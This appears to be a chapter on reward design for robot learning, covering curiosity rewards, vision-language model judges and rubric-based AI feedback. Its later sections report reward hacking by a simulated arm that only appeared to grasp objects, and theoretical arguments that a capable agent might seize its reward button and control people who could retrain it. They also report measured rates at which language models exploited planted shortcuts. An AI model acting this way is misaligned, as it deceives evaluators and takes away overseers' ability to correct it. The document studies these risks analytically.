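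### Boredom in a simulated robot

Huang and Weng tested the value system on a simulated robot that could keep its neck still or turn it 30 degrees left or right. In the first simulation, nothing in the scene moved. Staying still began with a value of 1 and each turn with a value of 0, so the robot mostly stayed still. Once it could predict the view, the value of staying still fell. The values of turning left and right rose at first, because turning brought unfamiliar views, and then fell too. After 300 steps, all three values had reached about zero, and the robot chose among the actions at random.

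The researchers then added a toy. Whenever the robot looked straight ahead, the simulator showed it a randomly chosen image of the toy. The robot's prediction kept failing, so staying still kept a positive value and became its most frequent choice. Finally, the trainers punished staying still and rewarded turning right. The robot then turned right almost every time, although the toy was as novel as before.

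SAIL behaved similarly. It watched a moving toy for about 20 steps, and when the researchers moved the toy to its left, it mostly turned left. This is weaker evidence about novelty than the simulations, because the trainers had also rewarded SAIL for watching the toy.

Huang emphasises that nobody has to define in advance what deserves the robot's attention, which makes novelty "applicable to any task". The formula contains nothing about toys or corridors. But in the simulation with the toy, the robot kept watching because the images came in random order and it could never learn which would come next. This is a weakness, since a flickering screen would have held its attention just as well.

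Such a screen could also make a lot of work for the trainer. If its novelty stays at 0.8, watching it gives a reward of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 per step. With Huang and Weng's discount factor of 0.9, watching forever is worth 0.16 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.6. One "good" press for turning away is worth 0.3, so she would have to press repeatedly to outweigh the reward for watching. Unpredictable events are common in real rooms too, and Huang and Weng limited SAIL to fewer than 50 states because people kept walking in and out during the tests.

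### Rewarding a fall in error

Oudeyer and colleagues list the novelty drive from Weng's group among the methods that send a robot where its prediction errors are largest. They warn that such a robot can get stuck watching noise. The robot might also keep running into a wall at speed, because it cannot predict how it will bounce.

They propose rewarding learning progress instead, which is the fall in prediction error:

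learning progress = earlier average error − recent average error

Suppose a robot can watch either random noise or a rolling ball, and novelty is simply its latest prediction error.

| What the robot watches | Earlier error | Recent error | Novelty | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Rolling ball | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A robot rewarded for novelty watches the noise, while one rewarded for learning progress watches the ball. If the second robot's prediction error for the ball then stays at 0.3, watching the ball also stops earning reward, and the robot looks for something else to learn.

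Progress is meaningful only if the robot compares similar situations. Suppose it looks away from the noise, where its error is 0.8, towards a blank wall, where its error is 0.1. If it simply compared its errors over time, it would record progress of 0.7 without having learned anything. Oudeyer and colleagues expect such a robot to concentrate on switching between activities. Their program, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, avoids this as follows:

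1. It stores every situation the robot has met, the action the robot took and what it sensed next.
2. It begins with all these examples in one group. When a group grows too large, the program splits it in two so that the results within each half are as similar as possible.
3. Each group has its own predictor and its own list of errors. The program averages roughly the latest 25 errors and compares this with the same average 15 examples earlier.
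4. The robot usually chooses the action whose group has recently shown the most progress. It sometimes acts at random, so it can also discover progress elsewhere.

The researchers first tried this on a simulated robot that had to predict its distance from a toy. One range of the robot's sounds made the toy jump to the robot, so the distance was always about zero. A second range made the toy stop, and the distance then depended on the robot's wheel speeds. A third made the toy move at random. After about 250 random actions, the robot concentrated on the sounds that brought the toy to it. Later it moved on to the sounds that stopped the toy, and it rarely made the toy move at random.

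Across 100 repetitions, the robot learned how its wheels affected the distance about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random. In the example that Oudeyer and colleagues describe in detail, however, the random robot was ahead for roughly the first 3,000 steps, because the curious robot was still experimenting with the easy sounds.

### A robot dog on a play mat

Oudeyer and colleagues also put AIBO, Sony's robot dog, on a baby's play mat with several toys. AIBO could turn its head, hit things with its leg, or crouch and bite. Its sensors detected whether a toy was in view, something was in its mouth, or something was swinging in front of it. It earned reward for getting better at predicting these three readings, and nobody rewarded it for biting or hitting anything.

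In one run, AIBO began with random actions and then spent a while just moving its head. Next it bit in all directions, and then it hit out in all directions. Later it aimed its bites at the toy it could bite and its blows at the toy it could set swinging.

Each run took several hours, so the researchers built a simulation from recordings of several thousand AIBO actions and ran it 200 times. Every run included a period of repeated successful bites, and 78% included a period of successful blows. In 34% of runs, the robot went through the whole sequence, first looking around, then making badly aimed bites and blows, and finally well-aimed ones.

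This result is impressive because the reward contains nothing about toys, but the designers had narrowed down what AIBO could discover. They gave it ready-made biting and hitting movements and marked the toys with tags it could easily recognise. They also let everything come to rest between actions, so each result depended only on the latest action. Biting and hitting toys were therefore among the few skills available. A household robot with hands could make progress at thousands of things, and might spend months on them without learning to sort toys.

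### Noise and large movements in newer studies

Researchers now call an agent's attraction to unpredictable things the noisy-TV problem. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, tackle it with two neural networks. One predicts the next observation, and the other predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is the log of that predicted error minus the log of the current error. Halving the error therefore earns log 2, about 0.69, whether the error falls from 0.6 to 0.3 or from 0.06 to 0.03.

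One of their tests used Mountain Car, the underpowered-car task that Knox and Stone had used for TAMER. The researchers replaced the usual rewards with three reward points at random locations and measured how much of the range of positions and speeds each learner explored. In the noisy version, the learner could take an extra action that froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers.

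| Source of intrinsic reward | Explored without noise | Explored with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Error in predicting what the learner can control | 90.9% | 12.8% |

With only five runs per method, the difference between 67% and 61% could easily be due to chance, but the fall from 90.9% to 12.8% is much too large for that. Several other methods explored more than learning progress when there was no noise. In a three-room maze, learning progress was just behind the best of them without noise and ahead of them all with noise. It therefore looks like the safer choice for a robot in a busy corridor, but not necessarily for one in a simulation without noise.

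Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to See through Action*, trained simulated robot arms entirely on intrinsic reward. An arm earned reward for views that its vision model reconstructed badly and for movements whose results it predicted badly. Rewarding raw prediction error favoured large movements, because these tend to change the view most. The researchers corrected for this by estimating the usual error for each action in each situation and rewarding only the error above that estimate.

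They then tested the vision models on 3,000 new images. Compared with rewarding badly reconstructed views alone, adding raw prediction error reduced the reconstruction error by 6.8%, and adding the corrected version reduced it by 14.5%. The corrected version also produced about a third less error than random movements. These gains are useful, but they are limited to vision, as the arms had no task to perform. A preference for large movements is also harmless in a simulation, but it could make a physical arm hit someone.

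The corrected reward differs from learning progress, although both use an expected error. Zarifis and colleagues reward errors that are larger than expected, while Hou and colleagues reward errors that are smaller than expected. Neither method rewards a perfectly steady error. If errors fluctuate, however, the arm is rewarded when they are unusually large and never penalised when they are small, so it could still get some reward from noise.

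Fluctuating errors also make progress harder to measure. *Subjective functions* (2025) describes noise in sensory errors as the main difficulty with learning progress. Researchers can avoid it by rewarding competence progress, which is improvement at a skill instead of at predicting sensations. In *tinyDSM* (2026), a framework for very small robots, each robot assesses how effective its skills are and uses its progress to guide which ones it pursues. But measuring improvement at a skill requires a standard of success, which someone or something has to supply.

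Curiosity may also affect how fast a robot learns more than what it can eventually do. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), robots practised 60 of 180 possible commands. Robots with curiosity then succeeded at 85.1% of the goals they had not practised. Those without it reached a similar level but took significantly longer.

### Knowledge a robot can check for itself

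Stoytchev, in *Five Basic Principles of Developmental Robotics*, gives a more general argument for letting robots direct their own learning. Programmers cannot foresee every object a household robot will meet, so their code rests on hidden assumptions. When one of these fails, the robot cannot test it, and a programmer has to repair the code. Stoytchev concludes that a robot should learn only what it can verify ("No verification, No learning"), a principle he takes from Richard Sutton.

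To verify something, the robot acts and observes the outcome, then repeats the action several times to rule out coincidence. Stoytchev wants it to begin with what is easiest to verify, usually its own body, and to attend to things it can partly predict. He cites an experiment in which 16-week-old babies could make a face on a screen move by kicking their legs. They were more attentive when the face did not respond perfectly. He sees no need for outside rewards to guide this exploration.

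Learning progress suits this approach because the robot can check its own predictions. It is also a better guide than partial predictability. A toy that responds at random to half of a robot's kicks will always be partly predictable, but the robot will soon have nothing left to learn from it. Progress then falls to zero, and the robot turns to something else.

However, a robot cannot find out what people want just by acting on objects. It can verify that a cup breaks when it falls, and by Stoytchev's standard it should drop several cups to be sure. A reward for learning progress would encourage this as long as the robot's predictions improved. Neither novelty rewards nor progress rewards distinguish learning to break cups from learning to put them away. Progress rewards give the robot no reason to repeat crashes that it can never learn to predict, but they still reward crashes that it can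 learn to predict, until it has learned to predict them. People therefore still need a way to stop dangerous experiments.

Stoytchev's principle allows a robot to learn from some warnings. He accepts knowledge that a robot could test, even if it hasn't, and uses this to explain how people can learn from the experience of others. A robot could therefore accept its owner's warning that cups break, but it would still need some reward for keeping them whole.

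From the start, developmental robotics was meant to include teaching. Stoytchev quotes a definition of the field in which robots develop through contact with a "physical or social environment". *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, includes imitation and social interaction alongside exploration guided by learning progress. Oudeyer and colleagues do not expect learning progress alone to motivate children's development, and they suggest adding it to other rewards in a weighted sum.

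Huang and Weng's formula has this form, so an engineer could replace novelty with learning progress and keep the buttons. The flickering screen would then add nothing (0.2 × 0) to the reward, and a single "good" press for turning away would outweigh it. The trainer would still have to teach the robot what she wanted, but her presses would no longer have to outweigh the novelty reward from every unpredictable thing in the room.

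Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026), in *From Language to Drives*, let a robot's owner state a purpose in words instead. They observe that robots that set their own goals often have no way to keep those goals relevant to users. In their system, the owner discusses the purpose with a language model until she is satisfied with its interpretation. A second model divides the purpose into missions, such as having an object in the hand, and gives each a weight.

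A third language model writes a formula, called a drive, for each mission. The drive is zero when the robot has fulfilled the mission and grows as the robot gets further from fulfilling it. The robot acts to reduce its drives, but it still has to discover which skills it needs. This lets an owner add a purpose after "birth" without rewriting the robot's program. If a formula is wrong, the robot will pursue the wrong thing, and an owner who knows nothing about drives can discover this only by watching what it does.

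## Using a general-purpose model as the judge

A robot's owner could also use a trained model to issue the reward. The model receives an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the table", and a video of the attempt, and it returns a number. To teach a different task, the owner changes only the instruction. This method is automatic and works for any task she can describe in words, while neither a reward button nor a reinforcement program offers both advantages.

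Engineers usually build these judges from a vision-language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, images and video. The model returns a number, which can be a score for the whole attempt, an estimate of how much of the task is done, or the probability that the robot will succeed.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two models to score robots' attempts at tasks from 1 to 5. Most public robot recordings show successes, so they had to create examples of failure. They changed the instructions attached to some videos, so that a robot correctly picking up a cup might become a robot failing to pick up a spoon. They also cut videos short, before the task was finished. They tested 22 models on 2,831 attempts whose scores people had checked. Their own models came first and fourth, but no model did well on every kind of task.

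In three simulated tasks, robots learned almost as well from a model's progress marks out of five as from the true reward, but clearly worse from a model's yes-or-no verdicts. Robots also tended to perform better when the judge was more accurate (correlation 0.83), so a judge's accuracy is worth measuring before training anything with it.

### Three ways to score a video

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, wanted to train on real failures as well. Failures are hard to mark, because a robot may get halfway, drop the object and start again. It is much easier to say that an expert's success is better than a failed attempt at the same task. Robometer therefore learns from comparisons, as reward models in RLHF do, but a program creates them automatically from more than a million recordings. There are three kinds:

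1. Two attempts at the same task, where one went better than the other.
2. Recordings of two different tasks, with the instruction for only one of them. The recording that matches the instruction wins, and the other counts as zero progress.
3. A successful recording and a copy in which part of the video runs backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work.

Robometer also learns to estimate progress from expert recordings, assuming that an expert halfway through a recording has done half the task. In scenes outside its training data, a version trained only on progress ranked good and bad attempts rather poorly, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. Adding comparisons and failed attempts to the training data raised the correlation to 0.64.

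*TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) requires no training. It shows an existing model the video so far, states that the video completes the task, and measures how probable the model makes "True" as the next word. The reward is the logarithm of that probability. This avoids asking the model to write a percentage, which freely available models do badly.

On 150 videos of successes, the average score was −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with a wrong one. These correspond to probabilities of about 19% and 0.6%, so the score depends on the instruction. But 19% is low for completed tasks, and the scores are better used to compare attempts than as probabilities. The results also depended on wording, with "True" separating successes from failures better than other words did, and putting the prompt into the usual chat format could make them much worse.

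In *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present eVTA₀, a model that predicts the probability that a robot will eventually succeed. They argue that progress is the wrong thing to estimate. A robot that has lifted a bowl is further along than one that hasn't, but it will probably fail if its grip is poor. The model learns from a robot's own attempts, each labelled only as a success or a failure.

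For the last moment of an attempt, the model's target is the outcome, 1 or 0. For every earlier moment, the target is the prediction for one step later, made by a slowly updated copy of the model. This works because the probability of success now must equal the average of the probabilities that could follow. Suppose half of all grasps turn out firm, with a 90% chance of success, and the other half slip, with a 10% chance. The value at the moment of grasping is then

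0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

Wu and colleagues subtract 1 from the success probability before using it as a reward, and Liang and colleagues subtract 1 at every step until Robometer detects success. Both changes prevent the kind of loop that generous human praise can create. For example, a robot that hovers near the goal with a success probability of 0.9 receives a reward of -0.1 per step instead of 0.9.

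| Method | Training data for the judge | Output | Use in learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | Over a million recordings, compared automatically | Progress and probability of success at each frame, and the better of two attempts | Rewarding a real robot arm as it practised |
| TOPReward | None beyond the existing model's | Log probability of "True" | Choosing which parts of demonstrations to copy most |
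| eVTA₀ | 1,600 labelled attempts per simulated benchmark, 50 per round on a real robot | Probability of eventual success | Rewarding practice in simulation and recorded attempts on a real robot |

In the last row, "demonstration-free" describes only the judge. Before any reward learning, Wu and colleagues trained the robot's policy on 20 expert demonstrations for one real task and 60 for the other. Someone or something also had to decide whether each attempt had succeeded.

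### True and false rewards on a real arm

Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on a robot arm that had to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. The arm's existing policy succeeded 20% of the time. The arm practised for about 40 minutes, or 10,000 steps, while Robometer supplied the rewards and ended each attempt when it detected success. A person only had to put the objects back. The success rate rose to 85%, compared with 55% when RoboReward supplied the rewards.

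In a second task, the arm had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. Success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. Each percentage comes from 20 trials. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one on the bowl task about one time in twelve, and a gap as large as the one on the corn task much less often.

The researchers also counted how often each judge was right when it reported success during the bowl training.

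| Judge | True rewards | False rewards | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| RoboReward | 6 | 45 | 12% |

RoboReward often gave full marks when the arm handled the wrong object, even though Lee and colleagues had changed the instructions on their training videos to teach that distinction. In the corn task, it often gave full marks when the corn landed near the pot, so the arm moved on to the lid too early. By the end of training, the arm often dropped the corn into various parts of the dish rack.

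The comparison isn't entirely fair to RoboReward. Liang and colleagues used the smaller of its two versions and had it score each attempt throughout, although Lee and colleagues designed it to score complete attempts. Lee and colleagues report that a real robot learned better with rewards from the larger version than with rewards from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, and came much closer to the results achieved with human rewards.

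Robometer's perfect record is also limited evidence of its accuracy, because a judge that was wrong 15% of the time would get 18 rewards in a row right about one time in 20. On another 100 attempts at seven tasks, Robometer detected an average of 77% of the failures and accepted 70% of the successes. It relies only on camera images, so it may not detect a weak grip until the object falls.

Wu and colleagues got far worse results from Robometer when they checked whether its progress estimates rose during successful demonstrations in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks. The correlation was −0.01, effectively zero, while Liang and colleagues had reported 0.96 on a different group of LIBERO tasks. After further training on LIBERO, Robometer reached 0.98. The gap between the two teams' results probably comes partly from how they set up the model or the scenes. Whatever the cause, a judge's published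 accuracy may not carry over to another team's robot.

On LIBERO's longest tasks, training with eVTA₀ raised the success rate by 10.8 percentage points, whereas training with Robometer lowered it by 13.8. But eVTA₀ had a considerable advantage because it had learned from attempts at tasks from the same benchmark. The real-robot results are more encouraging. After two rounds of 50 attempts each, with the judge updated in both rounds, a robot's successes in 50 trials rose from 32 to 42 when picking carrots off a moving conveyor and from 30 to 43 on a task with shuttlecocks.

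Wu and colleagues credit part of this to updating the judge as the robot changed. When they trained the judge only once, on all 100 attempts, the robot succeeded 36 and 39 times, which is six and four fewer than with updating. Those differences could easily be chance, so the experience with reward models in RLHF is better evidence for updating than this experiment.

### What a detection score of 0.965 means

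Chen and colleagues tested TOPReward as a success detector on 279 recorded attempts, 150 of them successful. Its ROC-AUC was 0.965 with a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.939 with an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.930 for Robometer.

An engineer turns scores into verdicts by choosing a threshold and accepting every attempt that scores above it. Lowering the threshold accepts more successes but also more failures. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of successes accepted against the share of failures accepted, for every possible threshold. The area under this curve, called ROC-AUC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen success will score higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

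The test contains 150 × 129 = 19,350 pairs of one success and one failure. A ROC-AUC of 0.965 means the detector put about 680 of those pairs in the wrong order. That is a strong result for a method with no training, although the detector combined scores from several prompts and was not simply the reward described above.

The gains on real robots were more modest. Chen and colleagues collected 50 demonstrations for each of six tasks and trained a robot to imitate them. TOPReward gave more weight to the steps where its score rose:

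weight = e^(0.2 × rise in score), up to a maximum of 2

A step that raised the score by 2 counted about 1.5 times as much as usual, and a step that lowered it by 2 counted about 0.7 times as much. Over ten trials per task, with credit for partly finished attempts, the robot scored 40.7 out of 60, compared with 28.7 for ordinary imitation. It improved on all six tasks but scored only 3 out of 10 at putting a toy car in a box and 2.3 out of 10 at stacking cubes.

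We can learn little from this experiment about how TOPReward would work as a reward for trial and error, because the robot copied demonstrations and never had the chance to discover behaviour that the judge overrated. Wu and colleagues found a possible weakness by playing LIBERO demonstrations backwards. A good progress score should fall as the robot undoes its work, but TOPReward's tended to rise. Chen and colleagues had shown that their score responds to the instruction, but a score can do that without detecting when things go wrong.

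### Why beginners receive more false rewards

The share of rewards that are correct depends on how often the robot succeeds, but ROC-AUC doesn't. Suppose a judge rewards 95% of successes and 5% of failures. A robot that has just started learning makes 1,000 attempts and succeeds in 20. The judge rewards 19 of those successes and 49 of the 980 failures, so only 19 of its 68 rewards, or 28%, are correct.

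In general,

share of rewards that are correct = s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × b)

where s is the robot's success rate, a is the share of successes that the judge accepts and b is the share of failures that it accepts.

| Robot's success rate | Share of rewards that are correct |
|---|---|
| 2% | 28% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 95% |

The judge is equally good in every row, but it gives more false rewards at the top because a beginner produces many more failures that it can mistake for successes. A test with equal numbers of successes and failures corresponds to the bottom row, so it doesn't show how many more false rewards a beginner would receive. More than half of the attempts in TOPReward's detection test were successes.

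This imaginary judge is also better than TOPReward. If the scores of successes and failures followed bell curves of equal width, then at a ROC-AUC of 0.965, a threshold that accepted 90% of successes would also accept 10% of failures. With a 2% success rate, only about 16% of the rewards would be correct. A stricter threshold that accepted 1% of failures would raise this to 55%, but it would reject about 40% of successes.

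Missing some successes is usually worthwhile if it avoids rewarding failures. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) reports an experiment in which researchers rewarded a robot for some failures and withheld reward for some successes. Rewarding failures did much more damage. A robot that misses a reward can earn one next time, but a false reward teaches it to repeat a failure. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) describes a similar result in the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where false rewards for following instructions were worse than no such rewards.

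In *VLAW* (2026), a model that judged robot attempts with a yes or no accepted too many failures. The researchers then counted an attempt as successful only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. This threshold substantially reduced false rewards on 40 attempts they had labelled by hand.

Starting with a more capable robot also helps. The arm in Robometer's test already succeeded one time in five, so even the imaginary judge would have been right 83% of the time. An engineer whose robot can't yet do the task could train it on demonstrations first, or start with an easier version of the task.

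A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. If two judges had the error rates above and erred independently, rewarding only the attempts that both judged successful would raise the share of correct rewards from 28% to 88% when 2% of attempts succeed. Independent errors are hard to get, because RoboReward, Robometer, eVTA₀ and the judge in *VLAW* all use models from the Qwen3-VL family, and TOPReward gets its best results with one.

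### AI feedback from principles and rubrics

Language models can judge text in much the same way. Someone writes down what a good answer should be like, and a model scores or compares answers by that standard. The scores can be used directly as rewards, or the comparisons can replace human comparisons in training a reward model.

In 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a well-known method that uses a language model as the judge. Its researchers wrote a short list of principles, and the model used them to choose the less harmful of two answers. A reward model then learned from those choices, though people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. In 2023, Harrison Lee and others at Google compared models trained with AI feedback to models trained with human feedback and found that people liked their summaries about equally.

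A rubric is more specific than a principle. For a question about a medicine, it might give two points for the correct dose and one for mentioning a dangerous interaction. An answer with only the correct dose would score 2/3. Developers choose the items and their weights.

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a study of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, tested how closely a model judge agrees with people. Six people and a model judged whether answers broke particular rules in a rubric, with two people rating each of 90 answers. The model agreed with individual people 86.7% of the time, compared with 88.9% agreement between people.

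Some of that agreement is luck, because two raters who often answer "no" will frequently match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The kappa was 0.71 between the model and people, and 0.76 between people. With only 90 answers, the difference is too small to show that people were more consistent. The kappa of 0.71 implies that chance alone would have produced about 54% agreement between the model and people. *Who Annotates in NLP* (2026) reports an equally close result for labelling research papers. The best model agreed with people 79.9% of the time, and people agreed with each other 79.2% of the time.

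Averages like these can hide a question that the model gets badly wrong. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used a model to label how chatbots respond when users disagree with them. Where two people had given the same label, the model matched it 84% to 96% of the time on most questions. It matched only 44.9% of the time on a question about what had happened to the chatbot's original claim, which had four possible answers. Merging these into two answers, that the chatbot kept the claim or dropped it, raised the figure to 85.2%.

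People also found the four-way question difficult, but that can't fully explain the low figure, which covers only cases where they agreed. Rubric writers would do well to test each question separately and simplify those on which the model does badly. Fewer categories aren't always better, though, since Lee and colleagues' robots learned more from five marks than from two.

Agreement also depends on which person the models are compared with. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three models judged whether sources supported the claims in AI search results. They agreed with one person on 90% to 95% of claims and with another, who had labelled different claims, on 80% to 90%. One model rejected 12 claims that the second person accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement. Somebody has to decide how much exaggeration is acceptable and write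 it into the instructions, because more data would not settle whether the model or the person was right.

These studies measured agreement on ordinary answers, so they don't show whether a judge would avoid the over-optimisation seen with reward models in RLHF.

### What happens to the human work

With a model as the judge, each extra judgement takes almost no human time. Wu and colleagues' simulated robots practised for 6,400 attempts with each kind of reward. A person who needed ten seconds to judge an attempt would have spent almost 18 hours on each of those runs.

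Automatic judgement saves less labour when a person has to be there anyway. In Robometer's test, someone put the bowl back in the rack between attempts and could have pressed a button to give the reward at the same time. Automatic judgement saves the most labour when the robot can reset its surroundings itself or practises in simulation.

People still set the standard, but much of it is now in the training data, where it is harder to see. Robometer is trained to treat the midpoint of an expert's recording as the point where half the task is done. If the expert spends the first half of the video reaching for a bowl, reaching counts as half the task, although nobody decided that it should. To change this, an engineer has to change the data and retrain the judge, whereas in a reinforcement program she could edit a line of code.

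The instruction supplies the rest of the standard by which the model judges progress. When Liang and colleagues gave Robometer a brief instruction to make coffee, its progress estimate stalled or fell even as the robot got closer to finishing. With a more detailed instruction, the estimate rose steadily. An owner who can describe a task only vaguely may therefore get poor rewards without knowing why.

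A fault in the judge can also affect many tasks. An error in Khepera's gripper program would have spoiled one behaviour. RoboReward rewarded near misses and wrong objects, which damaged training on both of the tasks that Liang and colleagues tried and could do the same wherever several objects are in view. A repair can also benefit many tasks, since one retrained judge can serve them all. But retraining may change verdicts that used to be correct, so an engineer should recheck the old tasks as well as the one that prompted the repair.

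## Testing whether the learner exploits its reward

A retrained judge can pass every recheck and still make mistakes in use, because the learner keeps producing behaviour the checks didn't cover. Suppose a robot has to put toys in a box and a model judges each attempt from a camera. If the judge accepts a miss because a shadow falls across the box, it has made an ordinary error. The robot is reward hacking if it learns to drop toys just behind the box, where the camera shows them as inside. It is reward tampering if it turns the camera towards a photograph of a full box.

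*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) distinguishes exploiting a mistake in the process that computes the reward from tampering with the process itself. It classifies tampering by its target. An agent could hack the program that determines its reward, manipulate the people whose feedback trains a reward model, or falsify the input, for example by gluing a picture in front of its camera.

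A single false reward looks the same whether it comes from an ordinary error or from the learner exploiting the reward. Training makes exploitation more common, so the difference becomes visible over time.

### How a rare error takes over

Suppose the robot's genuine attempts succeed 20% of the time. One attempt in a thousand lands the toy behind the box, and the judge always counts this as a success. In a simple model of learning, each round of training multiplies a behaviour's share of attempts by a factor proportional to its average reward. Dropping the toy behind the box earns five times the average reward of a genuine attempt, so the ratio of these drops to genuine attempts grows fivefold each round.

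| Rounds of training | Attempts that use the trick | Average reward | Toys really in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.20 | 20% |
| 3 | 11% | 0.29 | 18% |
| 5 | 76% | 0.81 | 5% |
| 6 | 94% | 0.95 | 1% |

Training can spread a judge's error from one attempt in a thousand to nearly all of them, even though the judge has not changed. This happens only if the learner can repeat whatever caused the error, because random errors average out.

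The trick also spreads faster when the real task is hard. If honest attempts succeeded half the time, the trick would only double in frequency relative to them each round, and would make up about 3% of attempts after five rounds.

### The hand that seemed to hold the object

Rewards from a human judge are no safer than automatic ones if the judge can't tell whether the learner has done the task or only appears to have done it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the work by Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. It learned instead to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

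The raters may have been careful and still misjudged the grasp, because a flat image gave them little sense of how far the hand was from the object. More ratings from the same camera would probably have reinforced the mistake. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. A second camera at the side might also have worked.

This case is near the border between hacking and tampering. The hand blocked the raters' view, as a picture glued to the camera would, but the camera and the software worked as designed. Training could have produced the behaviour simply by strengthening a pose that raters preferred, so it does not show that the robot intended to deceive people.

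### Would a capable learner seize the button?

A more capable learner might work out that all its reward comes through one button. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau argue that an ideal reward-maximiser would then take control of the signal. They imagine a "delusion box", any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs, including its reward. Rewards run from 0 to 1, so an agent with the box can give itself 1 at every step.

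Let p be the probability the agent assigns to having a delusion box, and r the average reward it expects without using one. Per step,

value of trying to use the box: more than p × 1

value of not using it: less than p × r + (1 − p) × 1

The second line generously assumes that honest work would earn the full reward if there were no box. Even so, using the box is better once

p > 1 / (2 − r)

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the agent will use the box by the time it is 67% sure the box exists, and if honest work earns 0.9, by the time it is 91% sure.

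Ring and Orseau reach the same conclusion about an agent rewarded for predicting its inputs, because it could feed itself a predictable sequence. They expect an agent rewarded for gaining knowledge not to use the box, since it would learn nothing about the world from inputs it had written itself. This is a theoretical point in favour of using some forms of curiosity as a reward.

They then allow the environment to change the agent's code. An agent that already gives itself full reward can lose it only if something alters the agent, so in a simplified case its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent that only tries to survive. Such an agent would have reason to control anyone who might reprogram it, including the person with the button.

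The argument relies on strong assumptions: the agent is an ideal planner that no computer could run, it has explored enough to discover the box, and it maximises reward by definition.

Everitt and Hutter show where such incentives come from by drawing arrows from causes to effects. For a robot that a trainer rewards with a button, the main path is

robot's action → toys → trainer's opinion → button press → reward

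An agent can have an incentive to control anything on a path from its actions to its reward. The designer wants the robot to move the toys, but the trainer's opinion and the button are also on the path, so the robot could mislead the trainer or press the button itself. If something affects reward only through the agent's later decisions, as a map does, the agent's only incentive is to get better information from it.

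A designer removes an incentive by removing the path that creates it. For example, if the robot rates its plans by its current reward program, it would gain nothing by rewriting that program tomorrow. Everitt and Hutter prefer such changes to locks and encryption, which they expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around. They also say that incentives describe behaviour in the limit of growing capability, and that behaviour in practice also depends on the training algorithm, the data and chance.

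Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues against expecting training by reward to produce an agent that pursues reward. In the algorithms he considers, reward makes the behaviour that led to it more likely. If a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the robot becomes more likely to recognise rubbish, approach it and pick it up. The robot may later discover what the button does, but its training has never reinforced acting to get the button pressed. If it has come to value tidiness, it might avoid pressing the button itself, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead of tidying.

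Turner responds to the objection that training selects whatever gets the most reward. He argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as rubbish ending up in the bin. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing creatures that pursue it above all else.

His argument also has gaps. He accepts that a robot might press the button by chance early in training, and advises keeping it out of reach until the robot can foresee the effects of pressing it. He had not worked out how the argument applies to language models, which are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. That later training could therefore strengthen reasoning about reward that the models may already do.

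Turner also reports Quintin Pope's remark that an AI would probably want control of the button even if it didn't care about reward, to stop people from changing its aims. Seeing an agent seize the button would therefore not prove that it cares about reward.

A choice between reward and the task would provide better evidence. Experimenters could train a robot to tidy up without letting it touch the button, and make sure it understood what the button did. They could then let it choose between pressing the button, which would leave the room untidy, and tidying the room for no reward. Controlling the button would have to give the robot no influence over its future training, so that Pope's explanation could be excluded. A robot that reliably chose the button across many tasks would support the view that training can produce reward-seekers, while one that kept tidying would support Turner's view.

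Ordinary reward hacking does not show which of the two views is right, because a program that cheats to pass its tests may be pursuing either the reward or the passed tests.

### Planting hacks to count them

Engineers can measure how often a model cheats without knowing why it does so. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted shortcuts in 21 text-based games. Each game gave the model a simulated file system, and a program recorded each time the model used a shortcut, so the count did not depend on a judge's opinion.

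The table gives the share of three-game runs in which a model used the shortcut at least once.

| Planted shortcut | Average of 12 models | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| A bug in the game's code | 34.8% | 50% |
| A file containing the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 60% |
| A hidden file containing the solution | 12.7% | 56.3% |
| A file that changes what the opponent reads | 3.8% | 31.4% |

A different model had the highest rate in each row, so testing a model on one kind of hack reveals little about the other kinds. The figures for single models are rough because each rate comes from 25 runs, five of each of the five games that contained a bug. A rate of 28% means about seven runs.

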